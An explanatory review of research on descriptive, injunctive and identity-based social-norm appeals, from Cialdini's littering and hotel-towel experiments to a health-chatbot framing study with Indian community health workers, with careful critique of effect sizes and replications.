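# Descriptive, injunctive and identity-based norm appeals in persuasive technology and their effects on behaviour

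## What are the three kinds of norm appeal, and what is persuasive technology?

Norm appeals are messages meant to change what people do by pointing to other people. A descriptive appeal cites what most people do. An injunctive appeal cites what people approve or disapprove of. An identity-based appeal ties the behaviour to a group the reader belongs to, or to the kind of person the reader is. Park authorities, charities and health departments have long put such messages on signs, posters and letters, and software designers now build them into websites, phone apps and chatbots. Interactive systems designed to change attitudes or behaviour are called persuasive technology.

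The differences between the appeals are easiest to see when the advice stays the same. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) worded one answer four ways for a study with 61 health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers were ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), women recruited by the public health system from their own communities to support mothers and newborns. All four versions told the worker to give BCG, the vaccine against tuberculosis, at birth or, failing that, within the first year.

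| Framing | How the answer began | Who seems to be speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "The BCG vaccine should be given at birth" | Nobody in particular (the picture showed a plain robot) |
| What peers do | "84% ASHAs in your block give BCG at birth" | "what other ASHAs around here are doing" |
| What an authority prescribes | "As per Health Department guidelines, BCG must be given at birth" | "the government" |
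| A peer's story | "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said" | "a fellow ASHA sharing her own story" |

The quotations on the right come from a pilot in which the researchers asked five ASHAs to describe the speaker behind each chatbot. The four chatbot answers are nearly identical in content, but the Health Department version uses "must" where the neutral one uses "should", and it adds that a late dose should follow as soon as possible. Its instruction is therefore firmer as well as more official.

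### Descriptive norms, injunctive norms and social proof

Most later research takes its vocabulary from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). A *descriptive norm* is what most people do in a situation. It influences people because they assume that what everyone does is probably sensible, and copying others saves them the trouble of working it out. An *injunctive norm* is what people approve or disapprove of, and it influences people through the prospect of approval or censure. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of, but they can differ. Nearly everyone condemns littering, for example, yet plenty of people litter. The paper's experiments used littering because it is easy to observe, widely disapproved of and expensive to clean up.

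Signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona illustrate descriptive and injunctive norms. Visitors were taking pieces of fossil wood, and Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested several messages at the start of the paths. One sign used a descriptive norm, that the vast majority of past visitors had left the wood in the park. Another, which the researchers classed as injunctive, had a plea not to remove the wood and a picture of a thieving hand under a red circle and bar.

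A descriptive norm is a fact or belief about what a group does. It persuades through *social proof*, the inference that a behaviour is right because others do it. In W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007), the psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a 1982 study by Peter Reingen in which collectors went door to door and showed residents a list of neighbours who had already donated. The longer the list, the more likely residents were to donate. Cialdini says the effect is stronger when more people do the behaviour and when they are similar to the person deciding.

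### Reference groups and identity

The *reference group* is the group whose behaviour or approval a norm message cites, such as the ASHAs of one block (a subdivision of an Indian district) or the past visitors to a park. Wadhwa and her co-authors first drafted the descriptive message about "many ASHAs", but changed it after staff of a local organisation told them that the block carries more social weight.

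According to the encyclopedia article *Reference Groups*, Herbert Hyman introduced the term "reference group" in 1942 for the groups that people choose to measure their own standing against, whether or not they belong to them. A designer can therefore pick the group that a message cites but cannot make the reader care about it. For example, one ASHA who was new to the job told the researchers that she did not yet know the other ASHAs in her area and, for now, found the departmental guidelines easier to go by.

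Hyman also wrote about reference *individuals*, single people who serve the same purpose, such as Radhika. Even a stranger can have this influence. The W. P. Carey School article describes a 1960s study in which New Yorkers were very likely to return a lost wallet after learning that another New Yorker had already tried to return it. The influence disappeared when the earlier finder was a foreigner.

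An *identity-based appeal* does not need information about what others do or think. An example for the BCG question is "You are an ASHA, and ASHAs protect newborns." It includes no percentage and no opinions from colleagues, and it works only on a reader who wants to be that kind of person. Chatbot designers already use the technique. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) included "identity labeling" among eight strategies they gave to AI models for persuading people to sign petitions.

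In practice the categories overlap. Cialdini's best-known example is a hotel sign about how most guests "who have stayed in this room" reused their linen. The sign is descriptive in form, but it also appeals to identity, because anyone staying in the room belongs to the group it describes.

### Two terms that changed their meaning

In Cialdini's work, injunctive norms concern what people in general approve of, and the penalty for ignoring them is other people's disapproval. Wadhwa and colleagues instead define them as what trusted authorities, such as the government or a supervisor, approve or expect. They cite a book by Cialdini and Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures for this definition, but they explain the effect by legitimacy and accountability, which is a different mechanism. Cialdini lists authority separately from social proof among his six principles of persuasion. An injunctive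 message in his sense would have read something like "Most ASHAs in your block think every newborn should get BCG at birth", and the Rajasthan study had no such wording. Its results for the Health Department voice are about authority and provide little evidence about peer approval, so "authority framing" is a safer name.

Researchers were treating requests as injunctive norms before chatbots. The injunctive sign in the Petrified Forest was a request from the park and did not report anyone's approval. To check how people would take it, Cialdini and colleagues showed the signs to 72 students and asked how far each would make them think about whether people approve or disapprove of taking wood. On a scale from 0 to 6, the negatively worded plea averaged 3.6 and a positively worded one ("Please leave petrified wood in the park") averaged 2.9. So a request can bring approval to mind without mentioning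 it, but only moderately, and some of what researchers have learned about "injunctive norms" may be about official requests.

"Narrative identity" has moved further from its original meaning. In personality psychology it means a person's own life story. *Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean, 2013) describes an internalised and still developing account that joins a reconstructed past to an imagined future and gives a life some unity and purpose. Psychologists who study it ask, for instance, whether people who find redemption in their suffering have better mental health. In the chatbot study, the term means advice presented as a peer's story, and the life story of the ASHA who reads it plays no part. Wadhwa and her co-authors cite McAdams and McLean for the idea, alongside two works on how stories persuade, and their chatbot is closer to the work on persuasion. The BCG answer is only one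 sentence about what Radhika said, so "peer testimony" describes it better than "story".

### Nudges, persuasive technology and conversational agents

Norm appeals entered public policy largely as *nudges*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word in 2008, define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is set up that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or greatly changing economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is an example, whereas a ban on sweets would not qualify. A letter with the line "Most people in this area pay their taxes" is also a nudge, at least in this light-touch sense.

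Mongin and Cozic (2018), in *Rethinking nudge*, point out that Thaler and Sunstein also use "nudge" for interventions that exploit failures of rationality and for those that repair the damage such failures do. None of these properties implies another. One of their test cases is the tax letter. Thaler and Sunstein classify this kind of influence as "following the herd", a lapse in reasoning, but Mongin and Cozic suggest that a taxpayer might read the line as a veiled warning, or might be willing to pay provided that others do. Either would be a good reason to pay. Their doubt is consistent with the 1990 account of descriptive norms, in which copying the majority is usually an efficient way to choose well.

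B. J. Fogg's *Persuasive Technology* (2003) defines *persuasive technology* as any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviours. An early example is the Body Awareness Resource Network, a program from the late 1970s that taught teenagers about smoking, drugs and exercise in the hope of changing their behaviour. Fogg excludes coercion and deception from persuasion. When students brought him banner advertisements with false alarms about their computer's resources, he ruled these out because they relied on lying. This exclusion matters for norm appeals because a false percentage is as easy to display as a true one. By Fogg's definition, an app that shows users the real share of neighbours who recycle is persuasive technology, but an app that invents the figure is not. The messages in the Rajasthan study were simulated, and the researchers explained this to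 every participant at the end of her session.

A *conversational agent* is software that interacts with people in natural language. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) cites a count of 161 synonyms for the term, from "chatbot" to "social robot". *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) defines the current type as a system that uses a large language model to generate and manage dialogue with users in real time, by text or voice. ASHABot, which answers Indian health workers' questions, is one example. The four chatbots with the BCG advice do not, strictly speaking, meet this definition, because participants saw only still images of a question and an answer. The study used images because a live model might have worded its answers differently for each person, making the comparison less reliable.

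### How researchers measure an effect

Studies of norm appeals report results in different units, which can make the same result look large or small. In Rajasthan, for example, community health workers (ASHAs) answering routine questions said they would follow 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones, with all four framings combined.

The gap is 26 *percentage points*, which is one percentage minus the other. It is also the study's measure of *calibrated trust*, the share of correct advice that people follow minus the share of incorrect advice that they follow. The 58.7% is the measure of *overreliance*, following the system when it is wrong. In relative terms, the ASHAs accepted correct answers 44 *per cent* more often than incorrect ones. Readers who confuse points with per cent can seriously misread results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*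 (2025) reports the advantage of a conversation with an AI model over a written message from the same model as both 2.94 points and 41 per cent. Both figures are right, and together they imply that the written message moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10.

An *odds ratio* compares odds instead of percentages, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

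(0.847 ÷ 0.153) ÷ (0.587 ÷ 0.413) ≈ 3.9

Wadhwa and colleagues describe this figure as "nearly four times more likely", a common mistake. The odds are nearly four times as high, but the likelihood is less than one and a half times as high. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the behaviour was to begin with. The same ratio of 3.9 would raise a behaviour that 1% of people perform to just under 4%, a gain of less than three percentage points.

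For outcomes on a scale, such as a rating of support from 1 to 7, researchers often use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a d of 0.15, the average person who received the message scores higher than roughly 56% of those who did not. Meta-analysts, who pool many studies, can convert an odds ratio to an approximate d by multiplying its natural logarithm by √3/π, so the odds ratio of 3.9 above becomes a d of about 0.75.

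The outcome a study measures matters more than the unit. Outcomes range from *attitude* (what a person thinks of something), through *intention* (what they plan to do) and *stated choice* (what they pick when the choice has no consequences), to *observed behaviour*. The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured several of these. Participants rated a petition on a 7-point scale, talked with an AI model, and then said whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could go to a separate website and enter their name and email address, and only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

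The persuasive conversations made people more likely to support the petitions and to sign them, but the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions and 0.18 across eight conditions in a second study. Neither was distinguishable from zero, though so few data points could miss a moderate relationship. The researchers found a plausible reason for the gap. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), however, AI models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points on attitudes, and the advantage carried over to real donations.

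Wadhwa and her co-authors call their outcome behavioural trust because they counted yes-or-no decisions instead of asking for ratings. Participants saw an image of a chat and were asked "Will you follow this chatbot's advice?", but nobody gave or withheld a vaccine based on the answer. That makes the outcome a stated choice on the ladder. The 1990 littering research is at the top because a hidden experimenter watched drivers find a handbill on their windscreen and noted who dropped it on the ground.

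## How do descriptive and injunctive norms change behaviour, and when do they backfire?

By 1990 some social scientists had dismissed norms as too vague and contradictory to explain behaviour. In reply, Cialdini and colleagues proposed the *focus theory of normative conduct*, which holds that a norm guides what people do only while their attention is on it. The theory also holds that descriptive norms draw on the wish to choose efficiently, and injunctive norms on the wish for approval. It therefore predicts that when the two conflict, people will follow whichever one they are thinking about.

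### The littering experiments

To test the claim about attention, the researchers watched 139 hospital visitors walk back to their cars in a parking garage. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups. As each visitor came out of the lift, a stranger working for the researchers either walked past or dropped a handbill in plain view. The dropped handbill was meant to draw the visitor's attention to the floor, which showed how other people behaved in that garage. Visitors then found a handbill on their own windscreen, with no bin in sight.

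In a later experiment with 127 visitors, the floor was always littered, but in alternating two-hour blocks the researchers swept the litter into three piles, a sign that somebody disapproved of littering. They got the idea on a windy day, when litter had blown into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and hardly anyone added to it.

| State of the garage floor | Littered after the stranger walked past | Littered after the stranger dropped a handbill |
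|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |
| Littered (later experiment) | 33% | 45% |
| Litter swept into piles (later experiment) | 29% | 18% |

People littered more on a littered floor, as earlier research had found, and the gap grew from 18 points to 48 when the stranger drew their attention to the floor by littering. Littering rose from 32% to 54% in the littered garage but fell from 14% to 6% in the clean one. If people simply imitated the stranger, it should have risen in the clean garage too. It should also have risen there if people hold back only to avoid spoiling a clean place, since the stranger had already spoiled it. But the groups were small, and neither change was statistically significant on its own. Only the combined pattern was significant, as in the swept-litter experiment.

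Cialdini and colleagues therefore looked for the fall in littering again, this time without a stranger. At an amusement park, 358 visitors took a handbill and then walked down a path where 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills already lay on the ground. On the clean path 18% littered, against 10% on the path with a single handbill and about 40% on the most littered paths. The drop from 18% to 10% could again have been chance. In a women's dormitory with 484 residents, the researchers placed a more conspicuous piece of litter, the end of a hollowed-out watermelon, in front of the mailboxes. Of the women who found a flyer in their mailbox, 10.7% littered when the floor was clean, 3.6% when the rind lay there alone and 26.7% when it lay among other rubbish. This time the drop was significant. The researchers still did not recommend adding a piece of litter to clean places, because a clean floor takes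 longest to collect two pieces, and by their account the norm begins to shift towards littering with the second.

Their last experiment drew attention to disapproval of littering without showing anyone litter. Drivers at a public library found one of five handbills on their windscreens. Of those whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10% dropped it. The rate was 15% for a request to recycle, 18% for one about turning off lights, 22% for a reminder to vote and 25% for an invitation to visit an art museum, which invoked no norm. Students had earlier rated recycling as close to the norm against littering and voting as far from it. Littering increased as the messages became less related to it. This trend was statistically significant, but only the 10% and 25% rates differed reliably from each other.

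### Why disapproval carries over to other places

A descriptive norm is information about what people do in one place, so knowing that people keep one car park clean is little help in deciding how to behave in another. Disapproval of littering, an injunctive norm, applies almost everywhere, so it should influence people across different settings. Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993) tested this reasoning on library visitors in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*. They introduced a stranger who picked up somebody else's discarded fast-food bag, which, unlike dropping one, shows disapproval of littering.

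In a clean car park, 37% of visitors littered when a stranger simply walked past, 11% when the stranger threw down a bag and 7% when the stranger picked one up. In a littered car park, the figures were 38%, 30% and 4%. Drawing attention to disapproval by picking up a bag therefore worked in both car parks, but the descriptive focus created by throwing one down helped only in the clean one.

The 30% figure fits the theory poorly. In the 1990 study, seeing someone litter on a dirty floor increased littering, but here it did not. Reno and colleagues suggest this is because the stranger in 1990 dropped a handbill like the visitor's own, whereas a dropped paper bag is less informative about what to do with a handbill. That may be right, but it gives imitation a larger role than it had in the 1990 account, because a falling bag draws attention to the floor as well as a falling handbill does.

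In another of their experiments, some of the 131 visitors met the stranger in the car park, where they could litter, and others met the stranger on a garden path behind a brick wall. The stranger put a bag in a nearly full bin to bring the descriptive norm to mind, or picked up a bag to bring the injunctive norm to mind. In the car park, 17% littered after the descriptive cue and 13% after the injunctive one, against 32% in the control group. On the path, the descriptive cue had no effect (36% against 33%), but nobody littered after the injunctive cue. Only 40 people met the stranger on the path, divided among three conditions, but an earlier experiment with 137 visitors supports the result. In that experiment, the picked-up bag reduced littering from 22% to 6.7%, with no detectable difference between the path and the car park.

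In the main experiment, one stranger binned their own rubbish and another picked up someone else's, but only the second had an effect at a distance. Reno and colleagues think sanctions explain the difference. Someone who bins their own rubbish shows how they themselves behave, while someone who picks up another person's shows what they think of people who drop it, and the onlooker might be one of those people. The researchers could not ask drivers what they had thought, so they described the scenes to 70 students. Of these, 91% said the picked-up bag made them think more about what people approve of than about what people do, and 87% said the opposite about the bag in the bin.

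In three further experiments with 552 adults, published in 2000, Carl Kallgren and colleagues, including Cialdini, found that people followed the norm against littering only when something had turned their attention to it. The researchers drew attention to the norm by raising people's physiological arousal, having someone model the behaviour, or making people attend to themselves. How strongly people held the norm also affected their behaviour only when they were attending to it. For message designers, this suggests that reminding people of a norm they already accept can be enough to change their behaviour.

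### The 2021 replication

For three decades, nobody reported trying to replicate the finding that a single piece of litter in an otherwise clean place reduces littering. Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) then tested it in *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct as tested by Cialdini*, using two preregistered field experiments and one online experiment with 1,798 participants in total. People again littered less in clean places than in littered ones. But a single piece of litter increased littering to the same level as in the fully littered setting.

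The online experiment makes the failure more puzzling. Compared with a clean scene, a single piece of litter made people more aware of the norm against littering and strengthened their impression that others there did not litter. Under focus theory, these two effects should lead people to litter less, but in the field their behaviour changed in the opposite direction. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021), in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing in replicating*, reply that the new field settings put people in high arousal, which narrows what they notice and consider. But arousal was also one of the methods that focused people on the norm in 2000, so this defence depends on what people focus on when aroused, which is hard to know in advance.

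The watermelon rind is therefore a poor basis for advice, but the finding that people litter more where others have littered is better supported. The replication did not retest the picked-up bag, which had large effects but in modest samples at municipal libraries. A written rule may not work as well as a person picking up rubbish. In an online study with videos, Dear-Ferguson (2025) found that adding an anti-littering sign did not change how people saw the norm. Gangl, Walter and Van Lange (2022) found that implicit reminders of reputation and nature reduced littering more than stating the injunctive norm outright.

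### Conditional preferences

Focus theory explains when a norm comes to mind, but explains less about whether other people's conduct is a reason to act. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri starts with that question, arguing that a norm exists only where preferences are *conditional*, meaning that people want to do something only if they hold certain beliefs about others. She distinguishes *empirical expectations*, which are beliefs about what others will do, from *normative expectations*, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. Both concern a "reference network", the people who matter to the decision, which is close to a "reference group" in other research on norm appeals. *Norm nudging* applies her account to policy.

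Bicchieri uses these terms to sort common behaviour into three types. A custom is something many people do for their own separate reasons, such as drinking coffee in the morning in Italy. Learning that fewer Italians now do so would give nobody a reason to stop. A descriptive norm is a pattern people want to follow provided that most others follow it. Her example is the side of the road people drive on. When Sweden switched from left to right on 3 September 1967, the government had to change everyone's expectations at once. A social norm is a pattern people want to follow provided that most others follow it *and* that most others think they should. Paying taxes honestly, recycling and refusing bribes are often social norms. Each requires some sacrifice, so a person who sees others complying may still be tempted to take advantage of them unless they also expect disapproval.

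Her use of "descriptive norm" is therefore narrower than Cialdini's, which covers anything most people do. In practice, citing a percentage can change behaviour only if the behaviour already depends on other people, or if the message can make it do so. A designer who cites the number of coffee drinkers is stating a true fact that won't change behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people in a town are deciding whether to sort their rubbish. Each will join in only once a certain share of the town is sorting, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 1% to 100%. Bicchieri's account does not use thresholds, so the numbers only illustrate how conditional preferences work.

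- Everyone believes that 40% of the town complies. The 40 people with thresholds of 40% or less sort their rubbish.
- A message convinces everyone that the true rate is 70%. Now 70 people sort.
- A message convinces everyone that the true rate is 30%. Only 30 people sort, and the ten with thresholds from 31% to 40% give up.
- A message gives the rate as 70%, but people only half believe it. Their new belief is 40 + ½ × (70 − 40) = 55%, and 55 people sort.

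The same kind of message can raise or lower compliance, depending on whether people had been guessing too low or too high. It changes the behaviour only of people whose thresholds lie between their old belief and their new one. If nobody had a threshold between 41% and 70%, the message about 70% would change nothing, however firmly people believed it. The gain is smaller still if some people also need what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, the belief that others expect them to comply. If ten of the 30 new recruits needed this belief and the percentage alone did not give it to them, only 60 people would sort.

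Vague wording can also weaken a norm appeal. "The majority" could mean 51% or 90%, and Bicchieri points out that people who would rather not comply can choose the lower reading, which gives them a much weaker reason to act.

### The boomerang in household energy use

A *boomerang effect* occurs when a message moves people away from the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007). They had in mind the campaigns against heavy drinking that nearly half of the US colleges in one survey were then running. These campaigns told students that their peers drank less than they supposed. Most students do overestimate how much their peers drink, but by various estimates between a fifth and nearly a half underestimate it, and they learn from the campaign that others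 drink more than they thought.

The researchers read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and hung messages on their doors. Each message listed the household's daily use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy. Half the households, chosen at random, also received a hand-drawn face, happy if they had used less than average and sad if they had used more.

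| Households | Message | Daily use before (kWh) | Daily use a week after the first message (kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

High users cut back, and low users who saw only the average used more. Among low users who also got a happy face, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Three weeks after a second message, the pattern was much the same, with low users who saw only the average still up by 0.98 kWh a day. Multiplying each change by the number of households gives the total saving. In the week after the first message, the 143 homes that saw only the average saved about 8 kWh a day between them, while the 144 homes that also got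 a face saved about 89.

However, Schultz and colleagues had no group without messages, so some of the fall among high users, and some of the boomerang among low users, could be regression to the mean. Households whose use is unusually high or low in one fortnight tend to move back towards the average in the next, whatever message they receive. For example, a family with guests in the first fortnight will look like a high user who then cut back.

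The drift cannot explain a difference between low users with and without the face, because it should affect both groups alike. But that difference is not very secure either. The t-statistics in the paper imply standard errors of about 0.39 and 0.23 kWh for the two changes, so the gap, in standard errors, is

(0.89 − 0.24) ÷ √(0.39² + 0.23²) ≈ 1.4

By convention, a gap needs to be about 2 standard errors to count as significant. The same calculation for the final readings gives about 2.0, after the researchers excluded 41 households that had moved between the above-average and below-average groups. So the happy face probably helped low users keep their use low, but the evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests.

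The face showed only that the researchers approved, and no household learned what its neighbours thought.

### When bad behaviour is common

Warning people that a problem is widespread may make the behaviour seem normal. Cialdini and colleagues suspected that this was happening at Petrified Forest National Park, where signs warned that visitors were stealing 14 tons of fossil wood a year. To test the idea, the researchers placed 20 marked pieces of wood along each of three paths, past one of four signs, for two hours at a time and counted how many went missing.

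| Message on the sign | Pieces stolen | Share of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood from the park | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

The experiment cannot show that the park's warning increased theft, although the result is often retold as proof that it did. Every path had a sign, so we don't know whether 7.92% is more than visitors would have taken without one. The difference between the two descriptive signs was not significant. Theft was significantly higher with the "many have removed" sign than with the other three signs combined, and significantly lower with "please don't remove" than with "please leave". The tests also treat each piece of wood as a separate event, although one visitor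 could have taken several. The study does support the narrower but useful conclusion that a plain request not to steal did much better than a complaint about how many people steal.

Corruption is a harder case, because refusing a bribe can have far worse consequences for a person than leaving a stone on the ground. Bicchieri cites research by Nic Cheeseman and Caryn Peiffer in which messages backfired after describing corruption as both common and disapproved of. She argues that when people learn both that a behaviour is common and that others condemn it, the information about what people do influences them more.

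This seems to contradict the library experiment, in which seeing a stranger pick up a bag reduced littering to 4% in a filthy car park. Attention may explain the difference. The stranger reminded people that others disapprove of littering without giving them new information about how many people litter, whereas an anti-corruption campaign that stresses how common bribery is draws attention to both disapproval and prevalence. Effort probably matters too, since keeping a handbill in the car is easy. These studies did not directly test either explanation.

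Citing only disapproval, as in "most people here think bribery is wrong", may not avoid the problem, because people can infer that many others do it anyway. In experiments by Bicchieri and colleagues, participants were told about a game in which players reported the roll of a die in private and could earn money by lying. Participants who learned that most players did not lie inferred that most also disapproved of lying, but those who learned that most players disapproved inferred that many lied anyway.

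Across 23 kinds of behaviour, people generally inferred approval from practice when the conduct was good, but not practice from approval. If they learned that most people give to charity, they inferred that most approve of giving, but learning that most approve did not lead them to infer that most give. With bad conduct, they did infer practice from approval, so people who heard that most residents approve of speeding concluded that most of them speed. In some cases, including bribery to win government contracts, the two kinds of information led to inferences of similar strength. For most good causes, though, readers who are told that others approve may still think that few people act on that approval.

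Descriptive messages are not generally weaker than injunctive ones. *Social Norms*, by Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues, summarises a pooled analysis that found the two about equally strong for environmental behaviour. Descriptive messages are at a disadvantage only where the accurate figure is discouraging.

### Citing a growing trend

When few people practise a behaviour but their number is growing, a message can cite the growth instead of the level. Bicchieri's example is open defecation in India, which she classes as a custom because people did it regardless of whether others did. Telling them that a growing number of households are building and using toilets can create a descriptive norm where none existed.

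Adding a trend to the message in the worked example might help, but it could also fail. Suppose the message reports a sorting rate of 30%, up from 20%, and readers conclude that the rate will soon reach 50%. If they act on the rate they expect, 50 people sort, ten more than before the message. If they act on the current rate, only 30 do, and the message backfires just as it would have without the trend.

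Picard and Banerjee (2026), in *Unpacking the side effects of social norm nudges*, tested a trend message on 2,775 people in England who were not vegetarian. Half of them read that the share of British people who had stopped eating meat rose by more than 50% between 2008 and 2019, and that more and more people were choosing plant-based dishes. Everyone then picked a dish from an online restaurant menu. The message raised the share who chose a vegetarian dish by 6.7 percentage points, even though a 50% rise can describe a small minority, such as an increase from 4% to 6%. Participants stated their choices but did not eat the dishes, although the researchers note that field tests of similar messages point the same way.

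The message's effect varied widely between people. Picard and Banerjee showed it to 2,782 other respondents and asked whether they too were trying to eat in a more climate-friendly way. They trained an algorithm on the answers and used it to predict how people in the main experiment would have answered. Among those classed as "trying", the message raised vegetarian choices by 10.7 points. The gain was 4.6 points among the "hesitant". Among the "unwilling" it was half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the message did not persuade committed meat-eaters but did not backfire among them either.

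At the end of the survey, people could give an environmental charity up to £10 of a £20 voucher that one in a hundred of them would win. In the group that responded most, those classed as "trying", people who had read the message gave about 87 pence less than people who had not. Picard and Banerjee suggest that the message felt like outside pressure, and that people did less once the pressure was off. The difference in donations is uncertain, because the algorithm was only 1.8 times better than random guessing at sorting people, and the researchers describe the donation results as underpowered. Across the whole sample, the message had no detectable effect on donations.

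It is also unclear how much of the gain in vegetarian choices came from the trend. No group was told only what share of people avoid meat, which is the message a trend is supposed to improve on. The text also cited *The Lancet Planetary Health*, a scientific journal, and described plant-based dishes as kinder to the planet, and either could have persuaded people on its own.

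## How do appeals to identity and stories about similar people work?

The trend message about eating less meat worked mainly on people who were already trying to eat that way, so what readers think of themselves seems to affect how they respond to a norm. Persuaders can appeal to a reader's sense of self by citing the norm of a group the reader belongs to, as in a hotel sign about earlier guests, by offering a label, as in "be a voter" instead of "vote", or by telling the story of someone who resembles the reader. People often call all of these "identity appeals", but the processes behind them differ, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the others do.

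### Following the norms of one's own group

*Social identity theory*, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people draw part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to. Even a trivial group can affect how people treat others. In Tajfel's best-known experiments, researchers divided schoolboys into groups, supposedly by their taste in paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The boys did not know who else was in their group, yet they gave its members more money than they gave the others.

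Turner and his colleagues later extended the idea to conformity. For example, a nurse deciding whether to have a flu vaccination might see a poster in the staff room that reminds her she is a nurse. She begins to think of herself less as an individual and more as a member of the profession, considers what nurses typically do, and gets vaccinated because she is one of them. If she were relying on social proof, she would get vaccinated because she took many people's choices as evidence that it was right, whatever their profession. She also doesn't need to expect anyone's approval, so she should behave the same way when nobody is watching.

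The theory implies that people will follow a group's norms more closely the more the group matters to them, provided something has brought the group to mind. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) tested this on hotel guests' reuse of towels.

### The hotel towel experiments

Hotels commonly ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. A study in a mid-priced hotel in the American Southwest compared this kind of sign with one saying that almost 75% of guests asked to reuse their towels had done so. Room attendants recorded whether guests reused at least one towel on their first eligible day. Among the 433 guests, the reuse rate was 35.1% with the environmental appeal and 44.1% with the norm message, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

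The 75% cited on the sign came from the company that supplies such signs, and it was the share of guests who reused a towel at least once during their stay. The researchers counted reuse only on the first day. They also ignored towels on door hooks, because a guest might have hung one there without meaning to take part. For these reasons, even the better sign produced a rate far below 75%.

The signs in the second experiment cited different groups. One cited the hotel's guests, and another cited guests who had stayed "in this room", with the room number. A third invited guests to join their "fellow citizens", and a fourth gave separate figures for men and women. The researchers also asked 53 other people to rate how important various group identities were to them on a scale from 1 to 7. Being a guest in a particular room averaged 1.96 and being a hotel guest 2.42, while the average across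 being a citizen, a man or woman, and an environmentally concerned person was 5.12.

The room sign did best, with 49.3% of guests reusing a towel, though it should have done worst if conformity depended on how important an identity is. The rate was 44.0% with the sign about guests in general, 43.5% with the one about citizens, 40.9% with the one about men and women, and 37.2% with the environmental appeal.

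Goldstein and his colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have learned that local habits are usually the best guide to local behaviour, and they may apply this rule even where it makes no sense, as when they follow the previous occupants of their hotel room rather than the hotel's guests in general. Alternatively, people may feel connected to others with whom they share something unusual, and far fewer people share a hotel room's history than share a citizenship. The second explanation resembles Tajfel's finding that schoolboys favoured a group that had meant nothing to them an hour earlier.

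The room sign, however, beat the other three norm signs only when the researchers combined the results for those three (49.3% against 42.8%). It led the sign about guests in general by 5.3 points, about 1.4 standard errors if the groups were of equal size, so that difference could easily be chance. The "fellow citizens" sign still cited what 75% of *guests* had done, so it did not test whether people follow a norm of citizens. The figure for each room was also fictional, since the paper calls the study cited on the signs "ostensible".

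### The German replication

Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, repeated the experiment in two hotels in a German town, with 724 observations in the first and 204 in the second.

| Sign | US hotel, second experiment | First German hotel | Second German hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | not tested | not tested | 64.3% |
| Environmental appeal only | 37.2% | 83.7% | 93.3% |
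| 75% of guests reuse towels | 44.0% | 85.6% | 71.8% |
| 75% of guests in this room reuse towels | 49.3% | 78.0% | 82.0% |

The norm signs did not outperform the environmental appeal in either German hotel. In the first, the room sign did significantly worse than the sign about guests in general. In the second, the room sign did better than the general sign, but not significantly, and the environmental appeal significantly outperformed the norm signs. However, only 30 guests saw that appeal, and the week without a sign came before the experiment rather than during it, so the last column is a rough guide.

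German guests reused towels so often that the norm signs had little room to improve on the environmental appeal. Bohner and Schlüter also consider whether 75% was too low a figure to impress Germans, but 64 local people they asked beforehand guessed, on average, that 46% of guests reuse their towels. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example of the town that sorts its rubbish, a message that raises people's estimate from 46% to 75% should persuade some of them to reuse theirs. Bohner and Schlüter also suggest that people who care about the environment attend to the environmental argument and pay less attention to what other guests do. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the hotel guests cared about the environment.

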